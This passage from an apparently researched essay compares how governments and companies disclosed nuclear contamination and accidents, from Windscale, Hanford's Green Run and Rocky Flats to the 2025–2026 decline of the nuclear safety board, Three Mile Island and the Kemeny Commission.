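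McNally and colleagues looked for thyroid cancer among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958, who were young children or not yet born at the time of the fire. The researchers grouped these people by the level of contamination where their mothers lived when they gave birth. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Contamination | Births | Thyroid cancers, 1981–2020 | Rate relative to the least contaminated area |
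|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 643 | 0 | 0 (0 to 3.01) |
| Intermediate | 4,066 | 5 | 0.79 (0.28 to 1.81) |
| Lowest | 51,377 | 80 | 1 |

The other two areas had five cases between them, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the least contaminated area. The study therefore found no excess, but with so few cases it can't rule out a tripled risk in the worst-affected area. It also missed any cancers before 1981, when complete national records began. Earlier calculations predicted perhaps 60 extra thyroid cancers across Europe, about eight of them in the affected parts of Cumbria. Eight cases spread over several decades would be very hard to detect.

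### Comparing Windscale with Chernobyl

Chernobyl released about a thousand times as much iodine-131 as Windscale. The exact ratio is uncertain. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that a 2007 re-evaluation doubled the estimate of Windscale's radioactive release. But even if the ratio is off by a factor of two or three, Chernobyl still released hundreds of times as much. Britain would have had far fewer thyroid cancers than the Soviet Union even if its government had responded equally badly.

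It is fairer to compare how quickly each government acted. *The Times* reported the Windscale milk ban four days after staff found the fire, while the first public health warnings in Ukraine came nine days after the explosion. The British warning came while most of the iodine-131 was still radioactive. But the British problem was much easier. Officials could protect most local children by stopping milk from one stretch of countryside, and they didn't need to evacuate a town. We don't know whether Macmillan would have been as open about a release that threatened Manchester.

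Macmillan also wanted to protect the reputation of British scientists, much as Gorbachev didn't want the Chernobyl accident to reflect badly on Soviet reactor equipment. But Macmillan couldn't have hidden the fire for long even if he had wanted to. Collecting milk from hundreds of square miles involved too many farmers, and their representatives could question him in Parliament. Less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, there was an explosion at a Soviet plutonium site, which the Soviet government managed to avoid officially acknowledging until 1989.

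### Reforms that stopped short of Windscale

Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist, to chair three committees on the Authority's organization, health and safety, and the technical evidence. Macmillan acknowledged that the technical committee still had to rely largely on the Authority's own experts (Hansard, 28 November). The government published the technical committee's report in July 1958 (Hansard, 1958). The committee recommended better instruments and other changes to Pile 2 before anyone tried to release the energy in its graphite.

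In 1959 Parliament passed a law requiring licences for civil reactors, and a government inspectorate separate from the Authority began to enforce it. This ended self-regulation at the new power stations, although the state still owned them. But the law exempted the Authority's own sites, including Windscale, where military secrecy made outside inspection most necessary.

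## Hanford and Rocky Flats: secret contamination in a democracy

American law, like the British law covering Windscale, left weapons plants without an outside inspector. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, it gave civilian reactors a separate regulator but kept the plants that made plutonium and bomb parts under officials who were also responsible for producing weapons. At Hanford, in Washington State, these plants had released iodine-131 over farmland since 1944, and residents found out in 1986. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, independent scientists found plutonium outside the fence in 1970, and federal agents raided the plant in 1989.

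### Government plants and private operators

The government owned both sites and hired companies to run them. Du Pont built and operated Hanford during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over in 1946. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats from its opening in the early 1950s, and Rockwell International ran it from 1975. The Army supervised Hanford at first, then the AEC supervised both plants, and the Department of Energy did so from 1977.

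Each successive agency set the production targets, paid the contractor and judged whether the work was safe. The law still describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these plants, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The contractors also made some of the safety judgments. At Hanford, a General Electric division decided day to day when it was safe to process reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress.

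The government also promised to cover the contractors' liability if a nuclear accident injured the public. Congress wrote this promise into the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Few companies would have taken the work without it, because one bad accident could have bankrupted them. But it also left them with less to lose from an accident, like Kornai's firms with soft budgets. At the same time, they controlled daily operations much as a private owner does in the model by Hart and colleagues. The arrangement could therefore combine weaknesses of public and private ownership.

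### Hanford's iodine

Hanford's reactors turned uranium into plutonium, and its chemical plants dissolved the used fuel in acid to get the plutonium out. This released iodine-131 as a gas, which went up the stacks and settled on the surrounding country. The simplest protection was to wait before dissolving the fuel, because after 90 days less than a two-thousandth of the iodine is left.

In the rush to build the bomb, the plants didn't wait that long. They released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to ACHRE, the committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate Cold War radiation experiments. This was more than ten times what escaped at Windscale, but one or two percent of what escaped at Chernobyl. Hanford's scientists knew that iodine was the most urgent hazard from their stacks, though not yet that milk was the main danger. Nobody warned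 the farmers.

Hanford also reduced its emissions without public pressure. In the AEC's early days, an advisory panel told the agency that wartime risks were no longer appropriate, and Hanford let its fuel cool for longer and installed scrubbers to clean the gas. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. Secret self-regulation therefore worked fairly well here for a time, at least after the wartime emergency ended.

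### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford deliberately released iodine. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Air Force hoped to work out how much plutonium the Soviets were making by detecting the gases from their plants. But when its aircraft had practiced at Hanford in March, they had lost track of the plant's ordinary emissions within two miles. In October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to create a stronger source.

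The operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so a quarter of its iodine-131 remained, and they left the scrubbers off. According to GAO, the short cooling time was meant to imitate Soviet operations, which the Americans presumed were less careful than their own.

The release was larger than planned. Calculations had predicted about 4,000 curies of iodine, but the test report recorded about 7,800, and a later recalculation raised the figure to about 11,000. The weather was wrong for the test, and the cloud hung over the area for several days before a storm dispersed it. Two contractor officials later disagreed about who had decided to go ahead. One said the contractor had judged the weather acceptable, while the other said the Air Force had overruled a reluctant AEC.

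An aircraft followed the cloud for more than 100 miles. Iodine settled on plants from Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, to Klamath Falls in southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Some vegetation had up to 400 times the permanent concentration that Hanford permitted, and some animals' thyroids had up to 80 times the local limit. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist repeating the release.

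The Green Run became notorious because it was deliberate, but it released only about one percent of the iodine that Hanford emitted overall. In 1945, ordinary operations released as much about every five days. ACHRE concluded that any health effects of the Green Run were too slight to distinguish from disease with other causes. It found no evidence that the planners had wanted to study the effects on people.

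### What the secrecy protected

Hiding the Green Run's purpose made sense, since the Soviet Union could have taken countermeasures. But as ACHRE points out, officials can keep the purpose of a release secret and still warn people about the risk. At Hanford they gave no warning. Secrecy had overridden safety there since the war, when Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, refused because it would have broken security.

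In 1946 officials at Hanford wanted to measure radioactive iodine in farm animals without alarming their owners. Two security agents took a biologist named Karl Herde around the local farms and introduced him as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He held his instrument over the animals' thyroids while the farmers were looking away. Herde later recalled that the deception was used because news of iodine in the region would have had a "tremendous public relations impact", and because other radioactive substances might have mattered to national defense.

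Officials had the same mixed motives in 1954, when they considered warning people about contaminated fish in the Columbia River. They worried that the figures might reveal how much plutonium Hanford was producing, and they also worried about the public reaction, so they published no figures or warnings for many years. A Soviet analyst might have learned something from those figures, but classification also let officials protect the plant's reputation without saying which reason mattered more, much as it had for Macmillan.

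### How the files came out

The Hanford Education Action League, a citizens' group in Spokane, began asking for the plant's records in the mid-1980s, and a local reporter, Karen Dorn Steele, was investigating too. In February 1986 the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages. Reporters and citizens who read them found references to something called the Green Run.

The test report itself took longer to come out. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request government documents, but it is hard to request a report that you don't know exists. Once people learned of the test from other documents, they filed requests and appeals, and the government declassified most of the report in 1989. The Air Force kept several passages secret, but GAO's investigators were allowed to read them and told the public that they contained no sign of an experiment on human beings. Soviet citizens had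 no equivalent auditor who could read secret documents on the legislature's behalf.

Congress was already looking into other cases. In late 1986, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described three decades of radiation experiments on Americans. Senator John Glenn later asked whether there had been other releases like the Green Run, and GAO found twelve. The agencies then searched further and raised the count of secret intentional releases to several hundred, most of them weapons tests in Utah and New Mexico.

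### Did the iodine make people ill?

After the disclosures, the government paid for a dose reconstruction, which estimates past exposure from records of releases, weather, farming and diet. Iodine-131 accounted for more than 90 percent of the dose from Hanford, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. Preliminary results showed that babies who drank local milk between 1945 and 1947 may have received doses well above modern limits.

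The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study then looked for the effects. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle used birth records to find people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties of eastern Washington. Doctors examined 3,440 of them with ultrasound and blood tests, without knowing who had received high doses. The researchers asked the participants, and their mothers where possible, where the participants had lived and how much milk they had drunk, then used the dose reconstruction to estimate each person's exposure. If Hanford's iodine had caused much thyroid disease, the disease should have been more common among people with higher doses.

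The study found no such relationship for thyroid cancer or any other thyroid disease it examined. This surprised many people because the average dose was about 174 milligray, roughly the same as UNSCEAR's estimate for children and adolescents who stayed in the areas contaminated by Chernobyl. Hanford released far less iodine than Chernobyl, but it did so near the same farms for years, and nobody stopped people from drinking the milk.

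When the government announced the draft results in January 1999, many downwinders, as people living in the path of the releases call themselves, didn't believe them. A National Academies panel partly supported their doubts. It thought the study well designed, but concluded that the draft overstated its power to detect an effect and that officials had presented the findings as more conclusive than they were. Nobody had measured these people's thyroids in the 1940s, so their doses had to be estimated, and errors in the estimates can hide a real effect. The study also found only about twenty thyroid cancers, too few to rule out a modest increase. The final report in 2002 took more account of these uncertainties and still found no link. Hanford's iodine probably caused no large epidemic of thyroid disease, but it may have caused some cases that nobody can identify.

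ACHRE had predicted the distrust in 1995, before the study was finished. It met a farmer, Tom Bailie, who described a "death mile" where he said every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer, and it doubted that any federally funded research could persuade him otherwise. If the releases were less harmful than people like Bailie feared, the secrecy had deprived them of reassurance they could trust.

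### Suing the contractors

Thousands of downwinders sued Hanford's former contractors, starting in 1990. The law largely shielded the government from claims over its policy decisions, but the downwinders could still sue the contractors. This supports the United Nations University chapter's argument that victims can reach a company more easily than a government. The courts also rejected the companies' argument that they weren't liable because they had followed government orders.

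The plaintiffs won very little. In 2005 a jury heard six test cases and awarded about half a million dollars in total to two people with thyroid cancer. The last claims were settled in 2015, by which time many of the original plaintiffs had died. Because of the indemnity, taxpayers covered the awards and the companies' legal bills, which ran to tens of millions of dollars. The companies had to defend their record in public, but contractors can't have learned from the suits to fear the cost of an accident.

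### Fires and plutonium at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats shaped plutonium into pits, the cores that set off nuclear weapons. Plutonium shavings can ignite spontaneously in air. On 11 September 1957, a month before the Windscale fire, some caught fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The fire spread to the building's exhaust filters and burned through many of them, and plutonium escaped from the stack. People in the Denver area learned little about it. A second fire, on 11 May 1969, was one of the country's most expensive industrial accidents up to then. Firefighters saved the roof, and most of the plutonium stayed inside.

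The second fire made local scientists suspicious. A group of them asked the AEC to test the soil outside the plant, and it refused. Edward Martell, a nuclear chemist in Boulder, and his colleague Stewart Poet took samples themselves. In 1970 they reported plutonium in the soil east of the plant, in some places at hundreds of times the level that weapons tests had left elsewhere.

AEC scientists confirmed that the plutonium was there. Most of it had come from drums of contaminated oil, not from the fires. The drums had stood outdoors and leaked since the late 1950s, and the wind had blown the contaminated soil towards Denver. A visible accident had led outsiders to discover a worse leak that the plant's managers had known about and kept secret.

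Martell's laboratory, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, got most of its money from the federal government, which also paid for Rocky Flats. State funding alone therefore didn't silence him. In Kiev in 1986, by contrast, the KGB took away the radiation meters. But exposure by an outside scientist didn't lead to a thorough correction at Rocky Flats, which went on making plutonium pits for almost twenty years.

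### The raid

By the 1980s the weapons plants faced environmental laws that hadn't existed when they opened. The Department of Energy claimed its weapons work was exempt from the hazardous waste law of 1976. A federal court rejected that claim in 1984, in a suit that environmental groups brought over a plant in Tennessee.

The Rocky Flats investigation relied on people who knew the plant. James Stone, an engineer, had warned Rockwell that its plan to mix toxic sludge with cement and store it as solid blocks would fail. He lost his job in 1986 and went to the FBI the next year. Some of the blocks turned out to be too soft to hold their waste. FBI agent Jon Lipsky and William Smith, an investigator from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also obtained an internal 1986 memo in which the Energy Department conceded that some of the plant's waste facilities were "patently illegal". In December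 1988 the FBI flew over the plant at night with a heat-sensing camera, and the images suggested that an incinerator was running when it was supposed to be shut.

A judge issued a search warrant based on this evidence. On 6 June 1989 the agents got into the plant by arranging a meeting about a supposed threat from environmental extremists, then told the managers they had come to search it. About 75 agents took part and carried away hundreds of boxes of documents.

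A grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies criminal charges, heard the case for more than two years. Its members wanted to indict Rockwell and several individuals, including Energy Department officials. The prosecutors refused and settled with Rockwell instead. In March 1992 the company pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The fine was a record for a hazardous-waste case, but it was less than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the plant. No individual faced charges. Prosecutors also said the evidence did not support the allegation about the incinerator, the most alarming part of the FBI's case.

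The prosecutors' reasoning shows what can go wrong when one party owns a plant and another runs it. They thought it would be hard to convict Rockwell's managers of crimes that the Energy Department had known about and tolerated. The jurors concluded instead that department officials should be charged too. Rockwell and the department could each point to the other's part in the offenses, and nobody was held personally responsible.

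The jurors wrote their own report, and the judge sealed it. A Denver weekly, *Westword*, published leaked parts in September 1992, and the judge released an edited version in January 1993. The foreman, a rancher named Wes McKinley, and other jurors publicly called for an investigation of the settlement, although grand jury secrecy law barred them from describing the evidence. They were still asking the courts for permission to speak more than ten years later.

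Neighbors of Rocky Flats did better in civil court than Hanford's downwinders. They sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 for damage to their property, and the companies settled in 2016 for $375 million. The government paid this settlement too, because it had indemnified the companies.

### Was it democracy, or the end of the Cold War?

The American record on disclosure looks worse than the Soviet record at Chernobyl if we compare only the delays.

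| Release | Regime | First official acknowledgment | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine, 1944–47 | Democracy | 1986 | 40 years |
| Green Run, 1949 | Democracy | 1986 | 36 years |
| Rocky Flats plutonium, from the late 1950s | Democracy | 1970 | Over 10 years |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | Democracy | 1957 | Within days |
| Explosion at a Soviet plutonium site, 1957 | Closed one-party | 1989 | 32 years |
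| Chernobyl, 1986 | Closed one-party | 1986 | 68 hours |

Hanford is more usefully compared with the Soviet plutonium site than with Chernobyl, since both made material for bombs and both governments said nothing about the contamination for more than thirty years. Chernobyl became known sooner because its fallout crossed borders and set off radiation alarms. Hanford's iodine fell mostly on Americans who had no instruments to detect it. Americans voted in ten presidential elections between the first releases and the disclosure, but they couldn't punish a government for contamination they had never heard of.

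The American cases differed from the Soviet ones after the facts came out. American residents got the files, sued, and saw one part of the state investigate another. The raid alone is weaker evidence of this difference than it seems, because the Soviet Union also put Chernobyl's managers on trial. But the Soviet authorities closed that trial to the public when the reactor's design might have come up. In Colorado, ordinary citizens on the grand jury accused the prosecutors of protecting the government, and a newspaper printed what they wrote.

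The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the end of the Cold War, rather than democracy, brought about the reforms. The court ruling on hazardous waste came in 1984 and the Hanford files in February 1986, when both countries were still making weapons. The raid took place five months before the Berlin Wall fell, at a plant that was still producing pits. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), from an American group that favors arms limits, dates the reforms to the years when the Cold War was ending but attributes them to pressure from citizens and workers and to revelations about the plants.

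Chernobyl is a stronger rival explanation for the later reforms. One of Hanford's reactors used graphite, as Chernobyl's did, and the Energy Department shut it down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it. Malone writes in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that Congress created a safety board for the weapons plants in 1988 to win public trust after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But Chernobyl can't explain the release of Hanford's files, which came two months before the accident.

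The end of the Cold War probably better explains why the plants stayed shut. If the government had still needed thousands of new warheads, it might have reopened Rocky Flats after a few repairs and fought harder to keep its records closed. Democratic institutions did open the weapons complex to scrutiny, but only after failing to do so for forty years, and falling demand for weapons made it much easier to keep it open to scrutiny. If that is right, a new arms build-up should strain the reforms.

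### The safety board in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent. It inspects plants and publishes recommendations that the Energy Secretary has to answer in writing, but it can't fine or close a plant. These powers have sometimes been enough to bring about changes. In 2010 and 2011, its staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about the design of a waste treatment plant at Hanford, which led to changes in the design.

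The board has had too few members to make formal decisions since January 2025, and only one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025. It also fell below the minimum under President Biden. After a year without a quorum, it was due to lose its power to issue formal recommendations, and could then do little more than advise.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) then began to lose access to information from the Department of Energy. In a July 2025 letter, the board told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals and the most serious access problems in its history. The department had stopped sending some regular safety reports, kept the board's staff out of meetings on hazardous experiments in Nevada, and withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety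 rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The board also said it had been unable to review equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electricity.

The department said that some of this material was internal or preliminary, or concerned buildings outside the board's authority, and some of it may have been. But the department never cited classification as a reason for any of the eight refusals. They look more like an operator keeping an inspector away from its deliberations than like military secrecy.

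The public has lost information too. By the summer of 2026 the board had stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it discussed with the department how sensitive they were, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Cary reported in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the department announced in August that the federal government would choose the members of a Hanford citizens' advisory board, whose seats local groups had filled for three decades.

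All this coincides with a push to make more weapons. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico has taken over Rocky Flats' old work and is supposed to make 30 pits a year by 2030. According to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), the board found in one of its last reports with two members that the department was putting new production capability at Los Alamos ahead of safety repairs. The timing fits the idea that demand for weapons weakens oversight, but an administration hostile to regulation in general might have done the same without a build-up.

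The outcome isn't settled. The White House asked for $45 million for the board for 2027, more than Congress gave it the year before, which suggests that it isn't trying to abolish the board. In late 2025 GAO had seen no evidence that safety had become worse. Washington State and the EPA can still hold the Energy Department to legally binding cleanup deadlines at Hanford. But in November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still complaining of unfilled seats on the board and refused requests for information. Neugeboren (2026) reported on the refusals in Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*. He could do so because the law requires the board to tell Congress whenever the department denies it information.

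## Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission: disclosure at a private plant

Unlike Hanford and Rocky Flats, civilian reactors in the United States had an outside inspector, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 28 March 1979 one of these reactors partly melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Private utilities owned the station, and one of them, Metropolitan Edison, ran it. Nothing about the station was classified, and the public heard about the accident within hours. But Metropolitan Edison had been falsifying safety tests for months, and the reactor's supplier had failed to pass on a warning that might have prevented the accident.

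### How the core melted

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had shut because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The company had added the light after the valve failed open during a test the year before.

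Emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the core covered. The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency water. The core overheated, and about a third of it melted, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, though other estimates are closer to half.

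The reactor vessel and the containment building held. Most of the release was xenon and other gases that the body hardly absorbs, and only about 15 curies of iodine-131 escaped. The Green Run at Hanford had released several hundred times as much iodine-131.

### Five days of contradictions

The company declared a general emergency at 7:24 a.m. and notified the state, as its emergency plan required. The first news came from a Harrisburg radio station, whose traffic reporter had heard that police and firefighters were mobilizing. The station's news director telephoned the plant and reached the control room, where a man said there was a problem and he couldn't talk. The station broadcast the story at 8:25, less than four and a half hours after the valve stuck.

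Metropolitan Edison said that morning that it had found no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. Just before 11 a.m. the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated the company's assurance that everything was under control. At the same press conference, a state engineer said that monitors had picked up a small amount of radioactive iodine. Scranton then learned that the plant had been venting slightly radioactive steam for more than two hours. At 4:30 p.m. he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe, and that it had given conflicting information.

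The NRC also got it wrong on Thursday 29 March, when one of its inspectors said at the governor's press conference that the danger to people outside the plant was over. That evening the inspectors received an analysis of the cooling water, which showed far more damage to the core than they had expected. At about 10 p.m. one of them telephoned the governor's office to say so.

The situation worsened on Friday, when a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant's vent stack. Officials at the NRC's headquarters near Washington had just calculated that a leak might produce that same dose at ground level, and they took the reading as confirmation. They advised the state to evacuate, and a county official told radio listeners that an evacuation might be coming. Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who said evacuation wasn't necessary. About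 two hours later, with Hendrie's agreement, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. More than 140,000 people left within days, according to the ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984*, far more than he had advised to go.

Meanwhile a company vice president, John Herbein, gave reporters a much lower figure for Friday's release. When they pressed him, he said he didn't see why the company had to tell them everything it did. On Saturday he declared the crisis over, but within hours Harold Denton, the NRC official President Carter had sent to the site, said it wasn't. The company then stopped giving briefings.

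The regulator caused the weekend's greatest scare. NRC staff feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel was collecting enough oxygen to explode, and the Associated Press reported their fear on Saturday evening. On Sunday, other engineers realized that the staff's calculation was wrong, because any oxygen would recombine with the hydrogen. The NRC didn't announce its mistake that day or tell the governor about it.

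A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to play down an accident, and Metropolitan Edison did so on the first day. This fits the view in the United Nations University chapter that private operators, like governments, begin with reassurance. But in less than a day an elected official publicly contradicted the company, which he could do because the state had its own radiation experts and didn't own the plant. The NRC didn't own it either, and its errors, which were alarming as often as reassuring, look more like confusion than concealment.

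Investigators later disagreed about how much the managers understood on the first day. Instruments in the core had shown temperatures above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and a hydrogen burn that afternoon had sharply raised the pressure in the containment. Managers said they had distrusted the temperatures and hadn't recognized the burn. An NRC inquiry concluded in 1981 that nobody had intentionally withheld information from the agency. Meyers (1981), in *Reporting Of Information Concerning The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a report for a committee of the House of Representatives, took a harsher view. A chronology in the NRC's files also accuses the managers of making the accident seem substantially less severe than they believed it was. Some of them probably knew more than they told the state, but their disbelief is also plausible, because few people in the industry expected a core to melt.

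### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. The operators there also saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water. They discovered the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so there was little heat to remove and it suffered no damage.

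The manufacturer of both reactors, Babcock & Wilcox, sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate. In November 1977 he wrote a memo proposing that the company tell its customers when it was safe to cut back the water, but the company didn't do so. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, wrote that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he proposed specific instructions for operators. The department that dealt with customers worried that following these instructions might overfill the system and damage it, and in August it sent the question back to the engineers. They still hadn't settled it when the accident happened.

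Others had noticed the problem. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out on paper that a rising pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in Davis-Besse. He finally met with two of the agency's five commissioners six days before the accident.

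No law or order stopped any of these people from warning the crew at Three Mile Island. The manufacturer knew about the mistake but didn't run the plants, and the utilities that ran them depended on the manufacturer to explain the reactor. The NRC received reports from all of them, but it was mainly looking for large accidents and had no system for spotting a pattern in small ones. Babcock & Wilcox may also have been reluctant to tell customers that operators could misread its reactors, but the memos suggest confusion more than a commercial decision. In the Soviet Union, officials kept the Leningrad accident from the operators at Chernobyl, but going without a warning is equally dangerous whether or not anyone withheld it.

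Similar failures are common before disasters. In *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) examined 45 past disasters, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and five continuing risks. He found more than 30 recurring reasons why information about danger gets lost or hidden. One is national security secrecy, but most could occur in any large organization. These include long chains of communication, a wish to look good to superiors, and ignorance of near misses elsewhere.

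One of Chernov's cases closely resembles Davis-Besse. In 2009 a turbine broke loose at Russia's largest hydroelectric station, run by a state-controlled company, and 75 workers died. Vibration had gradually weakened the bolts on the turbine's cover. The same thing had happened in 1983 at a station in Soviet Tajikistan, but the Soviet energy ministry hadn't told many other stations about it. Before the 2009 accident, a senior manager at the company's headquarters had told Chernov that executives were using the security service to check on their own stations, because station managers preferred to send reassuring reports.

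Chernov's list suggests that neither state ownership nor a closed regime is necessary for a warning to fail to get through. It can't show whether either makes this more likely, because his sample leaves out the warnings that got through and prevented an accident.

The American courts at least made the lost warning public. Metropolitan Edison's parent company sued Babcock & Wilcox for failing to pass it on, and settled during the trial in 1983 for $37 million in discounts on future services. Suing the state was harder than suing a company, as it was at Hanford. The parent company also sued the NRC, but an appeals court ruled that the law protected the government from the claim.

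### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The members included the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, the head of a conservation group and a woman who lived near the plant. Thomas Pigford was the only professor of nuclear engineering. No member worked for the utility or the NRC. Unlike the Windscale inquiry, which used a panel of insiders, the commission hired its own technical staff and questioned the industry's experts.

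In May 1979 Congress gave the Kemeny Commission the power to subpoena documents and take testimony under oath. The commission used these powers to obtain the Davis-Besse memos and questioned Dunn and his colleagues in public that summer. It reported on 30 October, seven months after the accident. Soviet officials took until the early 1990s to give a comparable public account of Chernobyl.

The commission found that the operators had turned a minor breakdown into a serious accident, but it put much of the blame on the people who had trained and equipped them. More than a hundred alarms had gone off in the control room in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to tell which ones mattered. The training simulator couldn't reproduce this kind of leak. The company had met the NRC's minimum standards for training and done little more, much as the model of private cost-cutting would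 predict when the rules don't specify quality well.

Above all, the commission blamed the attitudes of people in the industry and at the NRC. After years without a serious accident, they had come to believe that nuclear plants were safe enough, and they treated compliance with thousands of pages of regulations as if it were safety itself. The commission thought the NRC still had some of the old Atomic Energy Commission's wish to promote nuclear power, and concluded that the agency couldn't ensure acceptable safety without fundamental change. Legally separating regulation from promotion in 1974 had therefore not been enough to change how the regulator's staff thought.

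The report also had a chapter on the public's right to information. The commission found no systematic cover-up, but it did find that the utility had tried to play down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious, and that neither the company nor the NRC had planned how to inform the public. Reporters often didn't understand what they heard, but their coverage contained more reassuring statements than alarming ones. The commission wanted utilities and state agencies to decide before the next emergency who would speak and how the press would get technical help.

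| What the commission recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| One administrator instead of five NRC commissioners | Carter kept the commissioners and gave the chairman more power in an emergency |
| A permanent outside committee to watch the NRC | Carter set one up in 1980, but it was short-lived |
| An industry body to set and check higher standards | Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 |
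| Systematic study of minor failures | The NRC opened an office for it and hired Michelson to run it |
| Better training and simulators | Largely adopted |
| An approved emergency plan as a condition of a licence | Adopted in 1980 |
| Regional stocks of potassium iodide pills | No national program until the NRC offered pills to states in 2001 |

Most of the changes that would help operators went through, and the NRC kept its basic structure. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the operators might have closed the valve and avoided the accident if a database of incidents had existed earlier. This is plausible, since a backup valve was available and the crew at Davis-Besse had used theirs. The reform that took longest was providing potassium iodide pills to protect children's thyroids. The pills were cheap, but the NRC had argued for years that a national stockpile wasn't worth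 the cost.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* that the report's careful wording avoided clear answers, and he took the industry's relief as a bad sign. The commission's members did fail to agree on whether to recommend a halt to new reactors. Even so, a presidential commission had described a federal agency as unfit for its job, and anyone could read the evidence.

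### The falsified leak tests

The commission missed much of what the company had been hiding before the accident. The reactor's licence allowed no more than one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage from the cooling system. If a test showed more, the operators had to find the leak or shut the reactor down. From October 1978 they had trouble getting acceptable results. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, said he reported the problem to supervisors, who told him to fudge his reports. According to the ABA Journal, the crew ran the test day and night and reported only the occasional good reading. Hartman also described ways of distorting the result, such as adding hydrogen to a tank to make its gauge misread.

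The leak may have made the accident worse. Escaping hot water had kept the pipe beyond the relief valve hot for months, so when the valve stuck open on 28 March, the operators saw the high temperature and thought it was normal. An engineer on the NRC's investigation complained that its report had ignored Hartman's account, which he found believable and important to how the accident unfolded.

Hartman told NRC investigators about the tests on 22 May 1979, but they didn't follow up his allegations or report them to the commissioners. The case went to the Justice Department only after he told his story on television in 1980. The department then asked the NRC to put its own inquiry on hold until the criminal case was over, according to an NRC document. In November 1983 a grand jury charged Metropolitan Edison on 11 counts, according to NZPA's *Three Mile Island company accused*. No individual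 was a defendant in the case. The following February the company pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others. It paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into emergency planning near the plant.

The fine was trivial for a company whose cleanup cost about $1 billion. The NRC imposed a much heavier penalty by keeping the undamaged reactor, Unit 1, shut until 1985, partly because it doubted the managers' honesty. According to clippings in *TMI Alert Island Update 1984* (1984), the newsletter of the local anti-nuclear group Three Mile Island Alert, the agency had listed 63 questions of integrity that could block the restart. The NRC's chairman had at first opposed publishing the list. The agency also made the company keep anyone possibly connected to the leak tests out of sensitive jobs at Unit 1. *TMI Alert Island Update 1986* (1986) reports that even after the restart, an executive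 complained in an internal memo that employees still weren't convinced of the need for accurate records.

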